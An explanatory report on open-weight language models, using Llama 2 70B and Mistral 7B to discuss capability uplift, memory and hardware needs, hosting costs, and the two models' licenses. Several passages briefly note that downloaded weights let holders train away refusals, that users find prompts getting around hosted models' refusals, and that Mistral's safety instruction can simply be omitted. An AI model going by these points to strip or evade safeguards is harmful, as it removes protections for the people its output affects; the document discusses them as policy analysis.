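# Capability Uplift from Open-Weight Language Models: Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Their Successors

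## What was released in 2023, and what does "uplift" mean?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model that anyone can download, run and change. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and the French start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion, that September. The difference matters because a US definition from October 2023 covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Llama 2 70B met that size threshold, but Mistral 7B was too small.

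Newer models have long surpassed both Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which serve here as well-documented cases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through a developer's service or a licensed host.

The importance of such a release depends on whether it lets people do things they could not do before. Researchers call this gain "uplift", and measuring it takes more care than one might expect.

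### From parameters to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it uses in the calculation. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next in a real document, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token likelier. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. The result depends only partly on size. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also lists the model's architecture, training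 procedure and kinds of data as factors.

This kind of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this. Meta first trained the base model to imitate the responses in 27,540 examples of prompts with good responses. Annotators then made more than a million comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers, marking the better one each time. Meta used these judgments to train two scoring programs, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and adjusted the chat model toward answers that scored well. In one step, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the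 highest-scoring one. Meta also used these selected answers to train the smaller chat models.

The first stage takes far more computation than the second. The base models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the largest took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 196 years on a single chip. Someone who downloads the finished weights can build on them without repeating Meta's training.

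### What a download gives that a hosted chatbot does not

When a person types a request into a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, the text goes to the company's computers, where the weights stay. The company runs the inference and sends back the output. It can also screen or record the request, suspend the account or swap in a different model. A person who downloads weights has a copy of the model and runs it on their own computer or a rented one.

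NTIA describes several consequences of releasing a model's weights. The holder can fine-tune the model for purposes its developer never had in mind, including use in a language the original training data neglected, and can also train away its refusals. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, and cannot take it back, because people who already have the file can pass it on even if a website removes it. Private data can stay on the holder's own machine, which matters in healthcare and finance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a developer cannot ensure that every copy receives a safety update. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published the day Mistral 7B was released, presented much the same facts as advantages, saying that businesses could set their own guardrails and tone instead of accepting those of a "black-box" provider.

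Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the service. But the company can still respond to misuse it notices, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

Whether a model is hosted or downloaded depends on how people use it as well as how its developer releases it. Llama 2 was available on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from the first day, alongside Azure's own content filters. Those filters are part of the service, so people who download the weights don't get them.

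Meta called Llama 2 "open source", and many people use that phrase for any downloadable model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Neither 2023 model meets that standard, and few later ones do, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of training data that the formal open-source definition requires.

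### The two releases

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use under the company's own license. It released the weights of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it did not have time to red-team it sufficiently, according to Touvron and colleagues. Red-teaming means trying to draw harmful output from a model. More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They also tested whether the models could help someone produce weapons, and Meta described the findings from those tests as marginal. The training text came from publicly available sources and not from Meta's own products.

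Mistral AI released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023, after three months of work that included hiring the team. According to Analytics India Magazine, the company posted a torrent link on X before it put anything on GitHub. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The file, which Voicebot's *Mistral 7B* (2023) reported was 13.4 gigabytes, came under a standard license with very few conditions. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives the model's size as 7.3 billion parameters and reports that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company ran. The technical paper that followed in October, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues' *Mistral 7B* (2023), describes the architecture in detail but doesn't give the number of training tokens.

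Mistral AI also released a chat version of the base model, Mistral 7B Instruct. The company fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets and called it a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanism". Paul Röttger, who researches the safety of language models, objected in 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* that the company had either run no safety tests or chosen not to publish them. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this objection in the October paper. They reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test set when it was given a short standing instruction to avoid harmful content. But that instruction is only text placed before the user's request, and a person running the model at home can leave it out.

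The two releases differ in more than size. Meta put far more work into safety training than Mistral did, attached more conditions and published more about its data. Any difference in what people later did with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B could come from those choices as easily as from the parameter count.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the chance that a person completes a task with the model and the tools they already have, minus the chance that the same person completes it with those tools alone. In symbols, with *T* for existing tools and *M* for the model:

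uplift = P(success with *M* and *T*) − P(success with *T*)

Suppose office workers have an hour to write a small program that merges twelve monthly sales spreadsheets and deletes the duplicate rows. If 20 in 100 succeed with a search engine, and 50 in 100 succeed with a search engine and a downloaded model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

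| Person and task | Existing tools | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker merging spreadsheets | Search engine | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Professional programmer merging spreadsheets | Search engine | 96% | 98% | 2 points |
| Office worker building a payroll system | Search engine | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Office worker merging spreadsheets | Search engine and hosted chatbot | 60% | 61% | 1 point |

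The model is the same in every row. The programmer gains little because she hardly needed help, and the payroll system is too hard for the worker even with the model. In the last row, the worker already had a good assistant. A claim that a model "provides 30 points of uplift" therefore means little unless we know who the user is, what the task is and what the model is being compared with.

Skill in the subject is also distinct from skill with AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of this kind. One expected little uplift in a person who had never used a generative model, and perhaps much more in the same person after six months' practice. The comparison groups also vary, with some researchers allowing only a basic internet search and others providing specialist software or human experts. Uplift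 can also be zero or negative. If a model's confident mistakes cut the programmer's success rate from 96% to 90%, her uplift is minus 6 percentage points. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because not every such study finds an improvement.

Researchers usually estimate uplift by comparing groups, because someone who has already done a task can't attempt it again for the first time. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants took on cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a similar approach on ordinary office work, in a pilot study described in its *AI and the future of work*. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot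 tell whether a result came from the person and the model together or the person merely passed on the model's answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues also prefer a ratio to a difference, dividing performance with the model by performance without it. On that measure, the spreadsheet task in the table's first row scores 2.5 and the payroll system 2.0. These ratios are similar, although the model helps 30 more workers in 100 with the spreadsheet task and only one more with the payroll system. The ratio is useful for grave harms, where a doubling from a tiny base could matter a great deal. It becomes infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. The difference stays finite and can be read directly as a number of people, so it is better for asking who gains. But a small difference still matters if the task is dangerous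 or a million people try it.

Organizations define "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human user involved.

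### What the release itself adds

How much a model helps its user is one question. How much the public release of its weights adds, when people can already use hosted models, is another, and arguments about open weights often run the two together. The second question keeps the same formula and changes the baseline. With *H* for the hosted models a person can already use:

added by release = P(success with *M*, *H* and *T*) − P(success with *H* and *T*)

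The last row of the table is an example. The downloaded model adds 30 points for a worker who otherwise has only a search engine, but just 1 point for a worker who already has a hosted chatbot. Some people can't use a hosted chatbot, though. Their employer may forbid sending customer records to an outside company, or the service may refuse their request or have closed their account. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine workers in ten can use the hosted chatbot and one cannot. The release then adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 points on average, and about three quarters of that gain goes to the one worker in ten without access. The calculation is the same whether that person is a nurse with confidential files or a fraudster banned from the hosted service.

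For harms, researchers call this added amount marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found too little research to establish it for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the risk relative to closed models as unclear. NTIA's baseline includes every model whose weights are already public, so it grows with each release. Someone who had downloaded Llama 2 in July 2023 therefore had less to gain from Mistral 7B in September. Nobody can recall a released model, so each release stays in the baseline for later ones.

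## What computer does it take to run a model of 7 or 70 billion parameters?

Memory is the main obstacle to running a model. The weights have to fit in it, and its speed limits how fast the model generates text. Llama 2 70B has about ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B. In 2023, an ordinary laptop could run Mistral 7B, but Llama 2 70B was too big for any single gaming card unless the user accepted a severe loss of quality or speed.

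### Memory for the weights

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. So:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Meta and Mistral AI both released their weights at 16 bits. At that precision Llama 2 70B takes 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB), and Mistral 7B takes 14.6 GB. (News reports put Mistral's original download at 13.4 gigabytes, probably because some software counts a gigabyte as 1.07 billion bytes.)

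Halving the bits halves the memory, and storing weights with fewer bits is known as quantization. Owners of the weights can do this themselves, but most people download a copy that someone else has already shrunk. An uploader called TheBloke published such copies of Llama 2 70B on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF* gives the sizes for the smaller model. The real files are larger than the formula predicts:

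| Bits per weight | Llama 2 70B, formula | Llama 2 70B, real file | Mistral 7B, formula | Mistral 7B, real file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 GB | 73.3 GB | 7.3 GB | 7.7 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB | 41.4 GB | 3.7 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 29.3 GB | 1.8 GB | 3.1 GB |

Quantization divides a model's weights into small blocks and rounds the weights in each block to a few evenly spaced values. Suppose the weights in one block run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so the program spaces 16 values across that range, 0.05 apart, and stores only the number of the value nearest to each weight. A weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10, so the model runs with an error of 0.02 in that weight. Two bits allow only four values, 0.25 apart. The same weight is then rounded to 0.20, and the error is four times as large.

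To turn the stored numbers back into weights, the file also needs each block's starting point and spacing. In the format TheBloke used for the 4-bit copies, a block holds 32 weights, and eight blocks form a group of 256. The starting points and spacings take 96 bits per group, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole group take another 32. These 128 extra bits per 256 weights bring a "4-bit" weight to 4.5 bits. Larger blocks would need fewer extra bits per weight, but one unusually large weight would then widen the range and make the rounding coarser for many more weights. The files also keep some parts of the model at higher precision, and TheBloke's "2-bit" copy of Llama 2 70B averages about 3.3 bits per weight.

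TheBloke labels each file by how much quality it loses. The 8-bit files have "extremely low quality loss", the recommended 4-bit files are "balanced", and the 2-bit files have "significant quality loss" and are unsuitable for most purposes. The rounding method matters as well as the number of bits. TheBloke warns of "very high quality loss" in an older kind of 4-bit file and recommends a newer, smaller 3-bit file instead. These labels are an uploader's advice, not test scores. They are also identical for both models, so we can't use them to judge whether a large model tolerates rounding better than a small one. 4 bits is a common choice for home use. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, assumes it when estimating which models fit on a gaming card, and allows 0.54 bytes per parameter.

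### Memory for the conversation

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. To choose the next token, the model runs a series of calculations called layers, and in each one it compares the current position with the tokens before it. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The key is used in the comparison, and the value holds information that later tokens can draw on. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

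The size of the cache per token is:

layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

According to a configuration file on Hugging Face, Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each head works with 128 numbers. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes side by side, and the model stores one key and one value per head for every token. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, that takes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes (MB), per token. Llama 2 can handle 4,096 tokens at once, and a conversation of that length needs 1.3 GB. Mistral 7B has the same number and size of key-value heads per layer but only 32 layers, so it needs 0.13 MB per token, or about 0.5 GB for 4,096 tokens.

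Grouped-query attention makes the cache much smaller. Each layer of Llama 2 70B has 64 attention heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache for 4,096 tokens would take 10.7 GB. With the 41.4 GB model file, the total would be 52 GB, too much for two gaming cards with 24 GB each. With sharing, the total is about 43 GB, which fits.

Sharing keys and values among heads reduces quality only slightly. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) took an existing Google model, averaged the keys and values within each group of heads, and trained the result further, using 5% of the original training computation. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on summarization, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1. When all the heads shared a single set, the time fell to 0.24 seconds,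 but the score dropped to 46.6. These timings come from runs that could process up to 32 samples together, each with its own cache. One person chatting at home has a single cache that is small compared with the weights, so they should expect a much smaller gain in speed.

Touvron and colleagues found that grouped-query attention had a similarly small effect on quality in a 30-billion-parameter test model, but they used it only in the larger Llama 2 models. As a result, Llama 2 7B needs four times as much cache per token as Mistral 7B, which is about the same size. Grouped-query attention has since become the norm, according to *HydraHead* (2026).

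Mistral 7B also has a sliding window, which limits the size of the cache. Each layer uses at most the last 4,096 tokens, so the software needs only 4,096 slots and reuses them in rotation. Token 5,000, for example, overwrites the slot that held token 904. At about 32,000 tokens the cache takes 0.5 GB instead of 4.3 GB, and Jiang and colleagues report no loss of quality. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because the earliest token in the window drew on the 4,096 tokens before it in the layer below. Over 32 layers this gives a theoretical maximum reach of about 131,000 tokens, though detail may get lost along the way. Many home users had to wait for the smaller cache, because the popular program llama.cpp did not yet support the sliding window when TheBloke uploaded the Mistral files. Its users had to stay within 4,096 tokens.

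Newer models accept far longer texts. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a context window of a million tokens. A model with Llama 2 70B's layout would need 328 GB of cache for a text that long, more than twice the size of its 16-bit weights.

### Why memory speed limits writing speed

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B use practically all their weights for every token they write. The processor therefore has to read the whole model from memory each time, and for a single user it can do the arithmetic faster than the memory can supply the numbers. This sets a ceiling:

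tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Hardware Corner's *Llama 2*, a guide for hobbyists, gives the example of a 4 GB model on a desktop computer whose ordinary memory delivers 50 GB a second. That bandwidth limits the model to 12.5 tokens per second, and the guide's estimate for actual use is about 9.

Graphics cards have much faster memory. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that Nvidia's RTX 5070 has narrowly become the most common card among users of Steam, a store for PC games. It has 12 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 672 GB per second. The 4-bit Mistral 7B and a full 4,096-token cache take up 4.9 GB, so the card can generate at most about 137 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. The unquantized 16-bit version would not fit on the card, and even on a larger card with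 the same bandwidth it could run only about a third as fast.

Llama 2 70B is too big for that card, but a desktop with 64 GB of ordinary memory can hold the 4-bit version. With a memory bandwidth of 50 GB a second, it can generate at most 1.2 tokens per second, and at that speed a 500-token answer takes seven minutes. Adding a 24 GB RTX 4090, which has a bandwidth of about 1,000 GB a second, raises the speed only to about 2 tokens per second. If the card holds 20 GB of the weights, it reads them in 0.02 seconds, but reading the other 21.4 GB from ordinary memory takes 0.43 seconds. Two such cards can hold the whole model. If each holds half the layers and they work one after the other, the ceiling is about 23 tokens per second.

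A model processes the tokens of a prompt faster than it generates the tokens of an answer. It has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process many prompt tokens together and read the weights once for all of them. It generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one.

### Which machines can run them, and who owns one

The table puts the memory and speed limits together. The speeds are ceilings for one user, and real ones are lower.

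| Machine | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB of memory | 4-bit, with little room to spare | No |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 4-bit, about 10 tokens per second | No |
| Desktop with 64 GB and no large graphics card | 4-bit, about 10 tokens per second | 4-bit, about 1 token per second |
| One 12 GB gaming card | 4-bit, about 137 tokens per second | No |
| One 24 GB gaming card | 16-bit, about 65 tokens per second | 4-bit, about 2 tokens per second, half of it in ordinary memory |
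| Two 24 GB gaming cards | 16-bit, about 65 tokens per second | 4-bit, about 23 tokens per second |
| Rented server with eight 80 GB cards | 16-bit, for many users at once | 16-bit, for many users at once |

Mistral 7B is a tight fit on the phone because the operating system and other apps share its memory. TheBloke's page gives 6.9 GB for running the recommended 4-bit version and 5.6 GB for the smallest version. The *Mistral* page of LM Studio, a desktop app for running models, gives a minimum of only 4 GB for the smallest version. A newer model with 3 billion parameters, such as Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, would suit a phone better, since its weights take only about 1.6 GB at 4 bits.

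Steam's monthly hardware survey gives some idea of what people own, although PC gamers probably have better graphics cards than most. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 25.9% of those surveyed had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) adds that 51.4% had 10 GB or more, and that 5.4% had 24 GB. If these figures are accurate, about 77% had at least 8 GB, which is enough for Mistral 7B at 4 bits, but hardly any had enough for Llama 2 70B.

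There are good reasons to doubt the 16 GB figure. TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026) reports that only 6.8% of users had that much in August 2025, and a near-quadrupling in under a year is hard to reconcile with rising prices. HotHardware points out that the most popular card sold with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, accounts for just 2.4% of users, some of whom have the 8 GB version. It suspects that the survey is counting graphics chips that borrow the computer's ordinary memory. Steam's data collection has also changed. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve, Steam's owner, fixed a fault that misreported the memory of some cards, and that the survey now records whichever graphics chip in a computer has the most memory. Problems may remain, since Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) questions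 the memory counts for November too. Borrowed memory can still hold a model, but it is usually much slower than a gaming card's own, so the survey is a better guide to how many people can run a small model at all than to how many can run it quickly.

Epoch AI put the price of the RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500 in 2025. Since then, a shortage of memory chips has raised the price of graphics cards, particularly those with more than 8 GB, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). Those are the cards best suited to running language models at home.

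Even the RTX 5090 is too small for a good copy of Llama 2 70B. The 2-bit file barely fits, and it has the quality loss that TheBloke warns about. Epoch AI estimates that, at 4 bits, a single RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 up to about 40 billion. These limits look cautious because Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation at 8 bits per number, while the formula above gives 1.3 GB for a model with Llama 2 70B's layout. With the smaller cache, the limits rise to about 38 and 53 billion parameters, still well short of 70 billion.

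In 2023, then, the US threshold of "tens of billions" of parameters roughly matched the size of the largest model that a single gaming card could hold. The match wasn't exact, because a model with 20 or 30 billion parameters meets the threshold and still fits on one card.

### Large models that run like small ones

In Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the number of parameters determines both how much memory the model needs and how fast it generates text. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The processor reads only the chosen experts, so the model generates text about as fast as a much smaller one. Memory still has to hold every expert, because the router may pick different ones for the next token.

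Two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025 show the difference. Qwen3-32B is an ordinary model with about 33 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 31 billion, of which it uses roughly 3 billion per token. At 4 bits, both need 17 or 18 GB for their weights. On a desktop whose memory delivers 50 GB a second, the ordinary model can write at most 3 tokens per second and the mixture-of-experts model about 30, ignoring the cache. That makes the second model practical on a computer with plenty of RAM and no expensive graphics card. However, Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models generally do worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

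The same design has allowed open-weight models to grow far too large for home computers. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion and uses 32 billion. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, their weights take about 360 GB and 540 GB. Kimi K2's weights alone would fill 23 gaming cards with 24 GB each, not counting the cache. But the computer reads only about 17 GB of them per token, less than half as much as for Llama 2 70B at 4 bits, so a server with enough memory can run Kimi K2 faster than the older and much smaller model.

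Anyone can download an open-weight model, but who can run it depends on its size. Someone with one good gaming graphics card can run a model with 20 to 40 billion parameters. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models of that size trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 12 months on benchmarks. A trillion-parameter model requires a server, so in practice it can be run by companies, universities and people willing to rent one.

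### Paying someone else to run the model

People without the hardware can use a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and charges by the token. Hosts can be cheap because they serve many customers at once, and each time a server reads the model's weights, it can produce a token for each of them.

Serving many users at once greatly reduces the cost per token. Suppose, using invented prices and speeds, that a server costs $20 an hour. If it generates 100 tokens per second for a single user, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at about $56 per million. If it serves 200 people at 25 tokens per second each, it produces 18 million tokens an hour, at about $1.10 per million. Renting a whole server therefore makes little financial sense for one person with occasional questions, though it may for a business that keeps the machine busy.

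Each conversation in a batch needs its own cache, so the cache limits how many conversations a server can handle at once. Meta runs its largest models on servers with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Touvron and colleagues. With 80 GB per chip, such a server has 640 GB, of which Llama 2 70B's 16-bit weights take 140 GB. The remaining 500 GB has room for about 370 conversations of 4,096 tokens. Without grouped-query attention, it would have room for only 46. In Meta's tests of its 30-billion-parameter model, the version without shared keys and values ran out of memory at 128 simultaneous requests of about 2,000 tokens, while the version with them did not.

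People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company lose the privacy and freedom from monitoring they would have if they ran it on their own computer, so a nurse with confidential files is no better off than with a closed model. A person banned from one service gains more, because any company with suitable servers and permission under the license can offer the same weights, and some may check their customers less carefully than others.

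The customer also loses control over the exact model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for closed services, whose providers can change a model, its hidden instructions or its filters without notice. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Providers of closed models also rarely disclose how they quantize their models, although quantization can affect the output. A company that hosts open-weight models may name the model it runs, but the customer has to trust it about the instructions, filters and quantization. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers run a known version themselves and, where they can, keep a copy.

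Hosts also drop old models. Mistral now lists all three versions of Mistral 7B as deprecated or retired on its own service, and has done the same with GLM 5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3. People who have the Mistral 7B file can keep using it, and Hugging Face still counts nearly 10,000 downloads a month of TheBloke's copies.

A user can also rent a server and install the model on it, choosing the version, the quantization and any filters. The cloud company has no routine need to read the prompts, but it knows who is paying and can close the account. Only users who run the model on their own computer avoid an outside company altogether, and for them the tenfold difference in model size matters most. Llama 2 70B needs two expensive graphics cards to run at a comfortable speed, while Mistral 7B runs on a laptop the user may already own.

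## What do the release terms permit, and whom do they shut out?

Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model, but its license determines what they may legally do with it. Meta's own license for Llama 2 excludes some very large companies and bans certain uses. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software license with no such limits.

### The Llama 2 license, clause by clause

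People who want to download Llama 2 from its official Hugging Face page must first share their contact details with Meta. This may deter someone who wants to stay anonymous, but only slightly, because the license lets users pass copies on and recipients don't have to fill in a form.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. It covers commercial use, which Meta had not allowed for the first LLaMA model in February 2023. Users own the modifications they make. In return, they accept the model "as is" and agree to cover Meta's costs if someone else brings a claim against it over their use of the model. A hobbyist can probably ignore that last term, but a company that sells medical or financial answers could end up paying for Meta's defense as well as its own.

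Anyone who distributes Llama 2, or a model they have built from it, must include a copy of the agreement and a short copyright notice. People like TheBloke, who upload converted copies, can do this in a few minutes.

A company needs a separate license for Llama 2, which Meta may refuse for any reason, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. That month was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, so the rule shuts out only a few of the world's largest technology companies, such as Google and Apple. Even they may use a finished product that another firm has built on Llama 2. Because the date is fixed, a company that passed 700 million users in 2024 can go on using the model. The rule could still cause problems for a small company that hopes to sell itself to a much larger one, since its license is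 non-transferable and a buyer over the limit would need Meta's permission to get its own.

The license also forbids people to use the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and models derived from it. Developers often train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, as Meta did for its smaller chat models. The license bars them from using Llama 2's answers to improve Mistral 7B in this way.

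The scope of this ban is unclear. It covers the model's documentation, so read literally, it stops a developer from using even Meta's manual to improve a rival model. The license forbids improving only other large language models, but Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the ban as covering the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". Training a simple spam filter on Llama 2's output would therefore be allowed under the license's text but not under Meta's explanation of it.

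Users must also obey the law, including trade rules, and follow an acceptable use policy that Meta publishes on a separate web page. The policy bans military uses, espionage and weapons development (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). It also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In Meta's example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Researchers and government agencies can ask for exceptions, which Meta decides case by case.

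Meta may end the license of anyone who breaks any of these terms, and that person must then delete the model. A user also loses the license by suing anyone for infringement of the user's own rights by Llama 2 or its output. For example, a novelist who uses Llama 2 would lose the license if she sued, claiming that the model infringes the copyright in her books. Otherwise the license has no end date, and Meta cannot withdraw it.

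### What Apache 2.0 leaves out

Mistral 7B is released under Apache 2.0, a license the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004 for ordinary software. The license lets anyone use, modify and sell the work for any purpose, with no limit on company size, no use policy and no rule about outputs. People who distribute copies must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They may put their own terms on a modified version, so a company can build a closed product on Mistral 7B.

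Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent license. Without one, a company could let people copy its program and then sue them for using a patented method inside it. Apache 2.0 gives every user a license to any patents held by contributors that their contributions would infringe. A user who files a patent suit over the software loses that license, but one who files a copyright suit keeps it. The Llama 2 license covers Meta's intellectual property in general terms, and either kind of suit ends the whole license.

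The Apache grants are perpetual and irrevocable, so Mistral AI cannot add conditions for people who already have Mistral 7B.

### Four users under the two licenses

The licenses for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both allow a hobbyist to fine-tune the model on her own short stories and post the result online, with about the same paperwork. With Llama 2, she includes Meta's agreement and notice, and her model stays subject to the use policy. With Mistral 7B, she includes the Apache license and notes what she changed.

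A start-up that sells summaries of contracts can use Llama 2 70B or Mistral 7B for free, but the licenses differ on which models it can train with their outputs. If it wants to cut costs by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate Llama 2 70B's summaries, that model has to be Llama 2 or a derivative of it, such as a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. It could use summaries from Mistral 7B to train any model it liked.

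The Llama 2 terms also depend on a rival laboratory's size. A small company, such as Mistral AI in 2023, may sell a service that runs on Llama 2 but may not use Llama 2 to develop its own language models. This rules out training those models on Llama 2's outputs, and probably also using Llama 2 to grade or filter their training data. Google is large enough that it may not use Llama 2 at all without Meta's permission. Both companies may use Mistral 7B for all of these purposes.

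The fourth user is a safety researcher who wants to know whether training Mistral 7B Instruct, which Mistral AI released without any moderation, on refusals written by Llama 2's chat model would make it safer. The Llama 2 license forbids this experiment because it uses Llama 2's output to improve another language model. The license does allow her to train Llama 2 on Mistral 7B's answers. If she wanted to make a model worse, for example to study how bad behavior passes from one model to another, the word "improve" might not apply, but Meta's broader description of the restriction would still rule it out. She can ask Meta for permission, but then the company whose model she is studying decides whether the work goes ahead.

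The Llama 2 terms restrict most ordinary users very little. They are most restrictive for people who build or study other language models, including some who aim to make those models safer.

### The dispute over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, objected within days. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* cites two requirements the license fails. An open-source license may not discriminate against persons or groups, but Meta treats companies with more than 700 million users differently. It also may not restrict fields of endeavor, but Meta's use policy does. Lawfare found the same two faults in the license for Llama 3.2.

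The OSI opposes limits on what users may do because nobody can predict which uses will turn out to matter. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its developers never had to approve those uses. Meta's policy restricts work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, and some of that work could greatly benefit society. The OSI even objects to requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

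Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the release by saying that open source "enables many more developers to build with new technology". Meta's FAQ page now answers the question of whether Llama is open source by calling the terms a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse, without saying yes or no. Preventing misuse is a reason for the use policy, but it doesn't explain the 700-million-user rule or the ban on training other models, which protect Meta from competitors. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta probably wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what. The OSI accepts that Meta may want to limit competitors' use and objects only to calling Llama open source.

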